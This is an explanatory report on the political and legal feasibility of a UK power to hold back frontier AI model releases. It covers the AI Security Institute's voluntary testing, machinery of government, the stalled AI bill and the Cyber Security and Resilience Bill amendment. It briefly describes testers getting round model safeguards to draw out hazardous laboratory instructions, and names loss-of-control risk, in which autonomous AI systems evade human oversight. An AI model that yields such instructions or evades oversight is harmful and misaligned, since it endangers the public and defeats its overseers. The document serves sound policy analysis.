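# Political feasibility of a frontier AI release hold under UK pro-innovation policy

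## What is a release hold, and who in Britain could order one?

A release hold is a legally binding rule or order that stops a company from offering a new frontier AI model in a country for a set time or until the company meets a condition. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, mostly American and Chinese, build them. The best known in Britain are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which has its head office in London but is American-owned. The same model can write software, help with medical research and help someone plan a cyber-attack. Some politicians and researchers therefore want governments to examine a new model before the public can use it, and to be able to delay its release if it fails the examination.

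Suppose a company in California plans to launch a model worldwide on a Tuesday. The week before, British government testers find that they can get it to give hazardous laboratory instructions. They want four more weeks to find out how serious the flaw is and whether the company's repair works. Under a British hold, the company could still launch elsewhere on Tuesday, but it could not open the model to UK customers until the four weeks had passed. If the order set a condition instead of a date, the UK launch would have to wait until the repair passed the test.

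The order could only stop the company from offering the model to British customers. The company could still train the model and use it in its own offices. The order would also do little about an open-weight model, one whose files the developer publishes for anyone to run, because a British user could download the files from abroad and nobody could recall them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by a cross-party committee of MPs, points out that firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, outside British jurisdiction.

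In June 2026, according to a peer's question in *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (Westminster Brief, 2026), a transcript of Lords proceedings, the Trump administration gave Anthropic less than 90 minutes to cut off non-US citizens from two models, Mythos and Fable. The minister replying for the British government said that both had become unavailable worldwide. This was a withdrawal after launch, which is more drastic than a hold in the sense used here, and it meant that an American decision determined what British customers could use.

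The authority in law to impose a hold is a hold power. Britain does not have one.

### What the AI Security Institute can and cannot do

The testers in the example would work for the AI Security Institute (AISI), which Rishi Sunak's government set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gave it the research job of informing policy and supplying technical tools for governance and regulation. Kanishka Narayan, the Minister for AI, told Parliament in a statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), that AISI now has more than 100 technical specialists.

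Before launching a model, a developer gives AISI access to it. AISI's staff measure what the model can do in dangerous fields. In cyber-security, for instance, they track the length of the tasks that models can reliably complete. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told MPs in September that this length had doubled every five months since late 2024. Staff also try to get round the model's safeguards, the training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests, then report to the developer and suggest fixes. By April 2026 AISI had tested over 30 models, and according to a government answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence: Safety*, its findings had led to "tangible changes to AI models before deployment". On 3 December the Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore told the Conservative MP David Reed, in the written answer *USA: Anthropic* (2026), that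 AISI still tests the most capable models before their release.

All of this depends on voluntary access, which means that a company agrees to let AISI test a model before release. No law requires it to agree. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model in September. Ministers spent the following weeks in talks with the labs and the US government to keep AISI's access.

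If AISI and a company disagree about safety, the company's view prevails. AISI can argue its case to the developer and warn ministers. Ministers can call the chief executive, speak publicly or advise British businesses to take precautions, but neither AISI nor ministers can stop the launch. techUK (2024), the technology industry's trade association, explained that AISI did not intend its tests to label systems "safe" or "unsafe". The MPs' committee adds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when the public and company assessments differ.

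This may have happened recently. In the Lords exchange of 16 June, a peer said that AISI had found ways round the safeguards of Mythos and Fable 5 before their public launch, including weaknesses that could let a user get instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model regardless. The peer asked for a statutory power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister did not dispute the account. She answered that AISI had tested both models, that the government had worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies and regulators, and that each sector's regulators were best placed to handle AI risks. The case is weaker evidence than the peer suggested, because testers often find ways round safeguards and nothing in the exchange establishes that AISI advised against release.

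People who want a hold power disagree about who should have it. The peer wanted to give it to AISI. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, wants a dedicated regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that AISI should not become a regulator, since that would threaten its standing as a trusted and independent technical body. This concern has some merit, because companies show AISI unfinished models partly because it cannot punish them for what it finds. If Parliament did create a hold power, the most likely arrangement is probably that AISI would advise and a minister would order the hold.

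### Who decides

Until July 2026 that minister would have been in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Andy Burnham has since abolished. According to *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the government's fact sheet on the reorganisation, DSIT's work is divided among other departments, and AI strategy and AISI move to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates work across government.

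The Prime Minister therefore matters more to AI policy than he did when it had its own department. On 30 November, Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Cabinet committees settle disputes between departments, and their decisions bind the whole government. AISI can also contact him directly. The same day, he read to senior MPs from a letter in which AISI warned him that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" (transcript in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026).

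Narayan handles the subject day to day. He is a Minister of State, the rank below a secretary of state, and holds his post jointly in the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). He attends cabinet, as Penketh notes in *All change in government departments for the tech sector*, but he has no department of his own. Henry de Zoete directs AISI.

The AI Taskforce sits alongside them and reports directly to the Prime Minister. Its chair is Lord Vallance, formerly the government's chief scientific adviser. It is responsible for the government's overall AI strategy, and the fact sheet describes that work in terms of growth, prosperity and better public services. Safety is represented there too. In September the government made Jade Leung both vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed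 Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

Two departments inherited other parts of DSIT's work. BIST, which Jonathan Reynolds took over in the July reshuffle, handles science and innovation. It also gained the Cabinet Office unit that screens foreign investment for security risks. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport handles online safety and telecoms. The Foreign Office would also want a say in any order against an American company.

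In the example, then, de Zoete would take the problem to Narayan some days before the Tuesday launch, and Narayan would almost certainly take it to the Prime Minister. BIST would defend investment, and the Foreign Office would defend relations with Washington. A prime minister who wanted a hold would have few departments to win over, but if he hesitated, no secretary of state with a department and budget devoted to AI would argue for it.

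### How a power becomes law

British ministers cannot forbid a lawful business activity without authority from Parliament. A new power to do so requires primary legislation, meaning an Act that both the Commons and the Lords have passed. Such an Act can start in several ways, some much more likely to succeed than others.

A government bill is the surest start. Commons rules give government business priority at most sittings, so ministers largely decide what MPs debate and when. They announce their main bills in the King's Speech, which opens each session of Parliament, usually about once a year. A subject left out of the speech often waits for the next one. The May 2026 speech included a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let businesses test new products under relaxed rules. When peers debated AI regulation on 4 June, the minister cited that bill as an example of the government's approach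 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Backbench MPs and peers can introduce their own bills, but these get little time and seldom pass without ministers' help.

A quicker way is to amend a bill already before Parliament. The amendment must fall within the bill's subject, and the clerks of each House advise on whether it does. Both Houses must also agree to it. Peers often add clauses that the government dislikes, because no party has a majority in the Lords. The Commons, where the government has a majority, can remove them, and the bill then passes back and forth until one side gives way. The relevant bill is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, now in the Lords.

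Many Acts leave the detail to secondary legislation, which is rules that ministers make later under powers in the Act. Parliament can approve or reject these rules but can almost never amend them, and it very rarely rejects one. Secondary legislation is attractive for frontier AI because it is quicker to make. The Tony Blair Institute recommends keeping matters such as capability thresholds and testing methods out of primary legislation because they would soon be out of date. But a broad power lets a future minister do much that Parliament never debated, and peers in particular tend to object to that.

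### Does an existing law already allow it?

The MPs' committee lists the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment among ten gaps in the UK's framework. The most closely related statutes contain no such powers, with one partial exception.

When asked in January what the government could do about AI and weapons of mass destruction, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence: Weapons of Mass Destruction*, cited the Procurement Act 2023, which lets ministers keep risky suppliers out of public contracts. That would stop a government department from buying the model in the example, but it wouldn't stop anyone else. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block takeovers and purchases of sensitive assets, but not product launches. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the regulator Ofcom can ask a court to restrict a service, but only after the provider has broken its duties.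 The data protection regulator can order a company to stop processing personal data unlawfully. Italy's equivalent used such a power in 2023, and ChatGPT went offline there for about a month. But a dangerous capability is not in itself a breach of privacy law, and in Britain the regulator would make the decision, not a minister.

The partial exception is the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which allows ministers to make sweeping temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. Government lawyers might stretch the Act to cover the imminent launch of a model that could disable hospitals, but they would struggle to make it cover a model that AISI only wants to examine for another month. Ministers did not use these powers even in the Covid-19 pandemic.

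### Passing a power and using it

Whether a hold is politically feasible is really two questions, and the answers may differ.

Passing a power to order a release hold is feasible if the ministers now in office could put it into law before the next general election, due by August 2029, without giving up something they value more, such as a large investment or American cooperation. They would need the Prime Minister's consent, a bill to carry the clause and a Commons majority willing to keep it there. A law that only compels companies to submit models for testing would not count as a release hold, because a company could comply, fail every test and still release its model. Narayan has said he would look at compulsory testing if it came to seem useful, according to ITPro's *UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns*.

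Using a power is feasible if a minister would sign an order against a named company days before its launch, and then keep it in force for the full four weeks. The company could go to court or threaten to leave Britain out of later launches, British customers would see people abroad using a product they could not buy, and the American government might complain. The minister would have to weigh all this against a danger that AISI itself might describe as uncertain.

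Ministers may find a power easier to pass if they promise to keep it for emergencies, but the more firmly they promise that, the harder it becomes to use the power for an ordinary four-week delay. Even if ministers never used the power, knowing that they could stop a launch could give developers a reason to agree when AISI asks for an extra month.

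## What has the government promised on growth and on AI safety?

Labour won the July 2024 general election on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation" of the handful of companies building the most powerful AI models. By early December 2026 it had replaced its prime minister and abolished the technology department, but had still not introduced a bill. It has made much more progress on its promises to build computing capacity and spread the use of AI. Ministers have usually made the two kinds of promise together, so a power to hold releases would have to fit within a policy whose main purpose is to get AI built and used in Britain.

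| Date | Growth | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Sunak's white paper leaves AI to existing regulators | The same paper promises central monitoring of AI risks |
| February 2024 | Ministers keep the white paper's approach | They set conditions for binding rules on frontier developers |
| June and July 2024 | Labour promises easier planning for data centres | Labour's manifesto and first King's Speech promise requirements for frontier developers |
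| January 2025 | Starmer adopts the AI Opportunities Action Plan | The plan backs a larger AISI |
| February to June 2025 | Ministers promise to cut the administrative cost of regulation by a quarter | The AI bill slips twice |
| May 2026 | The King's Speech includes a Regulating for Growth Bill | It includes no AI bill |
| September 2026 | Ministers repeat that existing regulators will handle most AI | They reject an emergency "kill switch" |
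| November 2026 | Ministers present action on AI risks as a help to adoption | Burnham puts international principles before a British AI bill |
| December 2026 | Reynolds warns that a British law could cost access to the newest models | He rejects a compulsory testing law |

### A light touch, with an exception for frontier models

Rishi Sunak's government set the direction of British AI policy in March 2023 with a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Ministers decided against a new AI regulator and, at least at first, against a new AI law. They gave existing regulators five principles to apply in their own fields, including safety, fairness and a way for people to contest decisions. The medicines regulator would deal with AI in medical devices, and the Financial Conduct Authority with AI in lending. Ministers thought that rigid new duties would discourage companies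 and soon go out of date. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British policy from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes the strategy as governing AI at the point of use while avoiding direct regulation of the technology.

A hold fits badly with that design because it would apply before anyone in Britain had used the model. Regulation at the point of use begins when someone uses AI, such as a bank scoring a borrower or a hospital reading a scan.

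Ministers wanted the white paper to promote growth and to increase public trust in AI. They argued that people and businesses would be slow to adopt systems they did not trust, so on this view some regulation helps the market.

In February 2024, responding to the consultation on the white paper, ministers made an exception for frontier models. One such model can be used in thousands of products, so no single sector's regulator is responsible for it. Ministers said they would consider binding rules on developers if they lost confidence that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures, and if existing legal powers could not deal with the risk. The second condition is met today. Anthropic's refusal in September 2026 to submit a model to AISI partly met the first, although ministers say that AISI still tests the most capable models.

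Three months later, at a summit in Seoul that Britain co-hosted, 16 companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promised not to release a model if they could not keep its most severe risks below limits they would set themselves. This amounts to a voluntary hold, and each company decides when it applies.

### Labour's pledge and the Action Plan

Labour's manifesto of June 2024 promised what the Conservatives had said they "would consider". The first King's Speech of Keir Starmer's government, in July, was more guarded. *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech* (Deniston, Edwards and Bond) reports that the government promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, and that the accompanying list of bills included none on AI. In November, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said he would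 legislate within a year. He planned to turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and to give AISI more independence from ministers.

If Kyle had kept that promise, Britain would have a law on compulsory testing, but probably no power to hold a release, because he never proposed letting anyone stop a launch after a bad result. Critics are right that Labour broke its word on frontier AI, but it had promised something milder than a hold.

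The government's promises on growth took shape faster than those on safety. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped Sunak prepare the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan. Starmer published it in January 2025 and promised to carry out its 50 recommendations. Many are meant to increase the supply of computing power and data. Clifford recommended that the state increase its AI computing capacity twentyfold by 2030, create "AI Growth Zones" where data centres would get planning permission and electricity connections sooner, and open more public data to researchers. Other recommendations are about using AI in public services and helping British AI companies grow. Ministers justified the effort with an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could raise productivity by as much as 1.5 percentage points a year if the country embraced it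 fully.

Clifford treated the UK's light-touch regulation as an advantage over stricter countries and advised ministers to preserve it. He wanted every regulator to publish an annual account of what it had done to enable growth through AI. If that failed, he suggested, ministers might consider a central body with a higher tolerance for risk than the existing regulators have. He proposed no other new regulatory body. He also recommended that the government keep supporting and expanding AISI for its research.

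A year later, by ministers' own count, 38 of the 50 recommendations had been met, though the count gave a quick administrative change the same weight as a supercomputer. Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, did come into service in 2025. The government had also named five growth zones, but naming a zone takes much less time than building and powering its data centres. Clifford's proposal to loosen copyright law for AI training has not become law. The Academy of Social Sciences' *The AI Action Plan and Britain's Narrowing Path for Sustained Growth*, written for the plan's anniversary, argues that Britain's problem is less a lack of ideas than a weakened institutional capacity to turn innovation into growth. If so, the unfinished work depends heavily on private money, and ministers have more to lose from a quarrel with an AI company while they are still seeking that money than they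 would once the data centres were built.

Regulators also have a growth duty. The Deregulation Act 2015 requires a listed regulator to "have regard to" the desirability of promoting economic growth when it uses its powers, and in 2024 Sunak's government added Ofcom and two other large regulators to the list. The legal test is weak, since a regulator must consider growth but may decide that something else matters more. Political pressure has had more effect. In January 2025 ministers pushed out the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, Marcus Bokkerink, because they wanted more emphasis on growth, and replaced him on an interim basis with a former head of Amazon's British business.

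The growth duty would not bind a minister who ordered a hold. It could bind a new AI regulator if ministers added one to the list of regulators it covers, and a company challenging a hold in court could then argue that the regulator had given growth too little thought. This is a minor reason for having a minister, rather than a regulator, order the hold.

### How the AI bill disappeared

The bill was first delayed in February 2025, when the Guardian reported that ministers had meant to publish it before Christmas and now did not expect to do so before the summer. The government said publicly that it was still refining its proposals and would consult on them. Labour sources told the newspaper that ministers wanted to stay in line with the new Trump administration and feared that a bill would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. In the same month, Britain joined the United States in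 declining to sign the Paris AI summit declaration, and ministers changed "Safety" in AISI's name to "Security".

In June 2025 the Guardian reported that the bill would be delayed by at least another year. Kyle now wanted a comprehensive bill that covered copyright as well as safety. His ministers had just spent months fighting the Lords, where peers had used an unrelated data bill to seek protection for artists whose work AI companies use in training. Combining the two subjects made legislation on frontier models much harder, because the original bill affected only a handful of companies, while the new one would have set the AI industry against publishers, musicians and film-makers in a dispute that ministers did not know how to settle.

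By November 2025 ministers had stopped offering dates. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025) reports that when a peer asked about the bill, the minister replied that the government does not speculate on legislation ahead of future sessions. Ministers of all parties use this standard reply, which gives no reasons.

When the next session opened on 13 May 2026, the King announced 37 bills. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026) found no mention among them of further AI regulation, including on copyright. IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* (2026) called AI legislation "conspicuously absent". The law firm DLA Piper, in *UK the King's Speech 2026 cybersecurity at the forefront* (2026), interpreted this as a decision to address AI through reforms of particular sectors instead of a separate law. The Regulating for Growth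 Bill fits that interpretation. Its "sandboxes", which are trials under relaxed rules, allow a product to be released early under supervision, which is almost the opposite of a hold.

A week later an MP pointed out in the Commons that even Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, wanted compulsory vetting of models before release, and asked whether Britain should review its voluntary approach. According to Westminster Brief's transcript, the minister replied that existing law covered some of the misuse of Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, and that the government had "ongoing conversations on further policy". On 18 September the Guardian reported that Starmer's ministers had explored a law on testing models before launch but had let it lapse.

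Ministers blamed the delays on timing and drafting, but reporters found that the causes were Washington, investment and copyright. The reporters' account is more convincing, because a short bill about a few companies does not take two years to draft. It relies on unnamed Labour sources, some of whom presumably wanted the bill and were annoyed to lose it. But Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, has now made a closely related argument in public (described below), which makes the sources' account easier to believe.

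### Narayan's position

Burnham took over in July 2026 without much interest in AI. Khan (2026) recalls in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* that Burnham had said he needed persuading to have a cabinet minister for it.

Within two months his government had rejected a proposal for an emergency "kill switch", a legal mechanism that would let Britain cut off access to a dangerous model. This was the closest thing to a hold power that anyone had proposed to it. The government objected that blocking a model inside Britain would achieve little while the same system remained available, or was in development, elsewhere, according to the BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

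That objection also applies to a hold, but how strong it is depends on the danger. If a model can help someone design a pathogen, a British hold gives Britain little protection, because the pathogen could come from anywhere. But some flaws harm the people who rely on the model, for example by letting outsiders take over an AI agent that handles a hospital's records. In that case, a four-week delay in Britain protects British hospitals whatever happens in other countries. Ministers have addressed only the first kind of danger.

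The following week, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The government told them a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

Narayan set out the government's approach to regulation in an article for the Times that month. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, had written to him on 16 September about regulation. In his reply a week later, Narayan (2026) enclosed the article, denied having sent his cabinet colleagues a letter on AI regulation, and told Byrne that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Taken literally, that includes the power ministers had rejected earlier in the month, but it is the kind of phrase a minister uses to avoid closing off an option, so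 it is weak evidence of what the government intends.

On frontier risk, his practical emphasis was on defence, Ahmed (2026) reports in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'*, and the government's spending is consistent with that. In September, Narayan told MPs about £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and the other to build a government team that can respond when AI agents cause an incident. The November Budget added £500 million for testing frontier models, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office. This spending reduces the damage a bad model can do after release, and ministers can approve it without confronting a company.

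At the Labour conference in late September, Narayan also argued against legislating on the grounds that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He said the country lacks the electricity and data centres to build it, and that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

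John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS whom Breese quotes, thought that Narayan was overstating the law. Training on unlicensed material can infringe copyright, but the usual consequence is a civil claim by the owners, and a developer with licences for its material may train whatever it likes. The argument fits a release hold even less well, because copyright law restricts training in Britain, while a hold would restrict offering a finished model to British customers. Most leading models arrive from California already trained. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the maker of an image generator, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Narayan gave a reason why Britain needs no law against building a dangerous model, but not for leaving its release unregulated.

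Narayan sounded more ready to act in his speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). He promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and to use every power the government had. He also told companies not to release what they could not control. This instruction resembles the Seoul promise of 2024 and has the same weakness, because the company judges whether it has control.

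Narayan opened that speech with the factory inspectors of 1833. He said Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they achieved little until the state appointed people to enforce them. He meant that expert institutions matter more than new legislation, and he gave AISI as an example. The comparison doesn't quite work, because the Factory Act let inspectors enter a mill, make rules for it and fine its owner, while AISI has expertise but no equivalent powers.

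The government's formal position remained close to the white paper's. On 28 September, Lord Wood's written answer to a question about superintelligence repeated that existing regulators deal with "most AI systems" at the point of use, which leaves room for frontier models to be an exception. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government again stressed the role of specialist regulators on 20 November, in its reply to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers that wanted a comprehensive AI law.

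### The AISI letter and Burnham's evidence

Nine days after that reply, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, and its director of research, Nate Burnikell, wrote to the Prime Minister. They told him that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. *Burnham: AI is nearing a 'dangerous tipping point'* (Self, 2026) quotes their view that "there is no reliable evidence" that present safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. They stressed their uncertainty about how far the acceleration would go.

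De Zoete and Burnikell wrote in their letter that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". If they are right, a government that waits for proof before it asks Parliament for powers will ask too late, because even a hurried Act takes weeks and an ordinary one takes most of a year. But their warning is mainly about what happens inside the laboratories, where a company could use an unreleased model to build the next one without ever coming under a hold. The letter therefore makes a good case for having some legal power ready, but a weaker one for a release hold.

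Burnham read parts of the letter on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who chair the other select committees. He called the day "the start of a new conversation about AI", according to the transcript in the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026), and spoke of a change in the government's posture. He then put forward four principles:

- people should stay in control of AI and be able to intervene when it goes wrong;
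- developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts, perhaps working inside the laboratories, should check how developers manage those risks;
- AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

A hold could follow from the principle about independent checks, since a check has little effect if nothing happens when a company fails it. Burnham did not draw that conclusion. In the transcript published by Byrne, he described the principles as the beginning of a discussion about "global guardrails". He also said that people in the leading laboratories had told him intervention was needed. He asked the companies to be transparent and responsible voluntarily, and he offered AISI's help with independent evaluation.

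When asked whether he would bring in a dedicated AI bill, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come before national legislation, Business Quarter reports. He accepted that the Cyber Bill does not deal with the whole problem, and the government has set no timetable for anything further. His answer was consistent with his September speech to the United Nations, where he called for "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

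Burnham's preferred order of events leaves little time to legislate. He hopes to agree the principles, in the form of a Manchester Compact, when G20 leaders meet in November 2027. That would leave at most 21 months before the next general election. A bill that waited for the summit would need a place in a King's Speech, passage through both Houses and probably secondary legislation before anyone could order a hold. That is possible, but a single delay like those of 2025 would push it past the election. But Burnham also acknowledged that governments might have to begin putting safeguards in place before the summit.

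Reynolds took away some of that freedom six days later. Speaking to the BBC on 6 December, he rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of frontier models, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Constantin (2026) headlined the remarks *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*. Parliament has the power to pass such a law, but Reynolds warned that Britain might lose access to the newest models if it tried, because the companies are in the United States and China and could respond by launching elsewhere first.

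The Business Secretary's position is firmer than Prime Minister Burnham's. Burnham put a domestic bill second, whereas the Business Secretary gave a reason not to have one at all unless other countries act with Britain. He was also objecting to compulsory testing, which is much less of a burden than a hold. Since he fears that a testing law would keep new models out of Britain, he is unlikely to support a law intended to keep some of them out for a while.

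### Is pro-innovation policy itself the obstacle?

Pro-innovation policy directs regulators to the uses of AI, whereas a hold acts on the model. Over three and a half years, ministers have turned down or let lapse each of several invitations to make an exception. This record could be read to mean that the policy rules out a hold.

But ministers have repeatedly written an exception into the policy. Sunak's ministers did so in February 2024, when they set out the conditions for binding rules, and Labour included one in its election platform. Narayan has said that he will legislate where necessary. In October he listed occasions when the government had already overruled technology companies, including its ban on AI-made intimate images and its announcement of a social media ban for under-16s. Those companies are also mostly American. Ministers evidently do not think a light-touch policy forbids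 them to act. In the cases Narayan listed, though, the harm had already happened and parents were angry about it. A hold would require ministers to act on a test result that most voters had never heard of.

Most of the reasons ministers give for refusing also concern things other than innovation. They rejected the kill switch because they doubted it would work. Burnham wants other countries to move first, and Reynolds fears losing access to new models. A government with no particular enthusiasm for AI companies might raise all of these objections. If the facts changed, for example if the United States adopted compulsory testing, even a government keen on innovation could drop them.

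The policy is therefore better described as a preference that ministers can set aside. Supporters of regulation add that doing so would help growth, because people will not use AI they do not trust. Ministers say this too. In September Narayan told MPs that seizing the opportunity of AI "requires confidence in and understanding of the technology itself". Chris Elmore's written answer of 27 November said the purpose of international action was "addressing the most critical risks to drive adoption and enable growth". On this argument, a power to hold releases would help business, as aircraft certification helps airlines.

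The argument from trust has some merit, but it has been part of the policy since the 2023 white paper and has not yet led to a bill. Ministers can try to build public trust in AI by paying for more testing, publishing standards or requiring companies to report incidents, all without keeping a popular product from British customers. They have also offered no evidence that a hold would raise confidence. A hold might lower it for a time, since the government would be announcing that a well-known company's new model was not safe to use. The airline comparison also makes the case look stronger than it is, because certifiers have decades of agreed tests to rely on and AISI is still developing its own.

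The argument from trust does help in choosing between kinds of hold. A minister could present a short delay, for a named flaw that the company is already fixing, as part of getting a model into use safely. An open-ended ban on release would be much harder to present that way. Even a short delay would require Burnham to overrule the objection his Business Secretary made on 6 December. The argument from trust does not rebut that objection, because people in Britain can't learn to trust a model that its maker has decided not to sell there.

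## Could the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill supply the power?

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (the Cyber Bill) sets security duties for hospitals, power companies and other essential services. On 19 October 2026, while declining to bring in a separate AI bill, the government tabled an amendment that would extend the Cyber Bill to risks from the AI models those services use, and to the companies that build them. The amendment would probably let ministers have a frontier model inspected and tested, and it might let them keep the model out of British hospitals and power companies for a time. It almost certainly would not let them stop the developer from offering the model to everyone else in Britain.

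### What the bill does

The bill updates the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which came from an EU directive. The regulations require operators of essential services in energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure to secure the computer systems they depend on and report serious incidents. Each sector has its own regulator. Some digital companies, including cloud providers, have similar duties.

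The bill adds several kinds of company to that list, including larger data centres, firms that control large flows of electricity to smart appliances, and firms that run other organisations' IT. The minister explained why in the Lords on 14 July, according to Westminster Brief. An attacker who gets into one IT support company can often reach all its customers. The bill also requires a first report of an incident within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported in September that ministers had since broadened the test for which incidents must be reported.

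The law firm Travers Smith explains in *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* that these duties apply to the listed kinds of company wherever they are established, if they provide relevant services in the UK.

The bill did not list AI developers when the government introduced it in November 2025. Parliamentarians complained about this in the July debate, and *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn* (Howse, 2026) quotes the phrase "AI-shaped hole".

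### How an AI developer could come under it

Even without the October amendment, a regulator could reach some AI developers by designating them as critical suppliers. Under the bill as introduced, a supplier has to meet four conditions:

- it supplies goods or services directly to an organisation that the bill regulates;
- it relies on computer systems to do so;
- an incident affecting those systems could disrupt an essential service;
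- the disruption would probably have a significant effect on the economy or on daily life.

Suppose an electricity company uses a Californian developer's model to decide when to charge and discharge its batteries. The model runs on the developer's own servers, and an attack on them could cause a blackout in part of the country. The energy regulator could designate the developer after consulting it, and the developer could appeal to a tribunal. If the company used the model only to draft letters to customers, the regulator would have no good reason to designate the developer.

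The word "directly" matters because many organisations get their AI through someone else. A hospital might use a model inside software from a British firm, which rents it from an American cloud provider, which has an agreement with the developer. Under the original test, the hospital's direct supplier is the software firm. Smith (2026) goes further in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an article for the website UnHerd, writing that if an energy company or data centre uses a model, or a product built on an open-weight one, both the model and its developer could fall within the bill as a critical supplier. That is plausible for a developer with a contract. It is less plausible that a Chinese laboratory that published a model's weights two years ago is supplying a British power company that downloaded them, unless the October amendment broadens the meaning of supply.

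### What the October amendment adds

On 12 October, Narayan told Parliament that he was considering how to strengthen the bill against two AI dangers, cyber-attacks and loss of control. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes loss of control as autonomous AI systems evading human oversight. Narayan wanted to find out about near misses as well as incidents, and to investigate AI incidents properly so that organisations could learn from one another.

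The government tabled the amendment a week later. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that it is meant to help the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, a purpose that sounds like accident investigation. In Smith's more alarming account of the same clause, ministers would have very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and require them to test their own models, with sanctions for those that refused.

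The government's account and Smith's are compatible, because the government is explaining what it wants the powers for and Smith is describing how far they could reach under a minister with other aims. To find out why an AI agent shut down a pumping station, for example, an investigator has to question the developer, see its records and test the model.

The clause will have little effect on its own. Telecompaper reports that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry will follow. Ministers will presumably use that legislation to settle which developers have duties, what they must report, which tests they must run and who may inspect them. The most important detail for a release hold is whether developers must test a model before supplying it or only after something has gone wrong, and they won't know that until the rules are set.

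For the most serious breaches, the bill as introduced lets a regulator fine a company up to £17 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If the same limit applies to AI duties, a developer with annual turnover of £20 billion could be fined up to £800 million. But a fine comes after the breach, so if a company broke the law by launching a model without completing a compulsory test, the model would stay on sale while the regulator decided the fine.

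### Could ministers use it to delay a release?

Suppose the bill is law, its detailed rules are in force, and the energy regulator has designated the Californian company. AISI wants to delay the company's Tuesday launch because the model gives hazardous laboratory instructions.

The bill would be of little use for delaying a model over biological risk. It covers the security of the computer systems that essential services rely on, and instructions for making a pathogen do not threaten those systems. Since *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture* in 1968, British courts have held that a minister must use a statutory power for the purposes of the Act that granted it, so a minister who used a cyber-security law this way would probably lose in court.

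If AISI instead found that outsiders could take control of the model's agents working inside a power company's systems, the bill would fit the danger well and give the minister a strong tool. Part 4 lets ministers give directions to regulated organisations for reasons of national security, and a company that disobeys one faces a higher maximum fine of 10 per cent of turnover. When it introduced the bill, the government gave closer monitoring and the isolation of high-risk systems as examples of what a direction might require.

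On the narrow reading of this power, the minister would direct the electricity company not to install the new model until the developer had repaired it. The launch would still go ahead on Tuesday, and office workers, students and software firms would have the model that afternoon.

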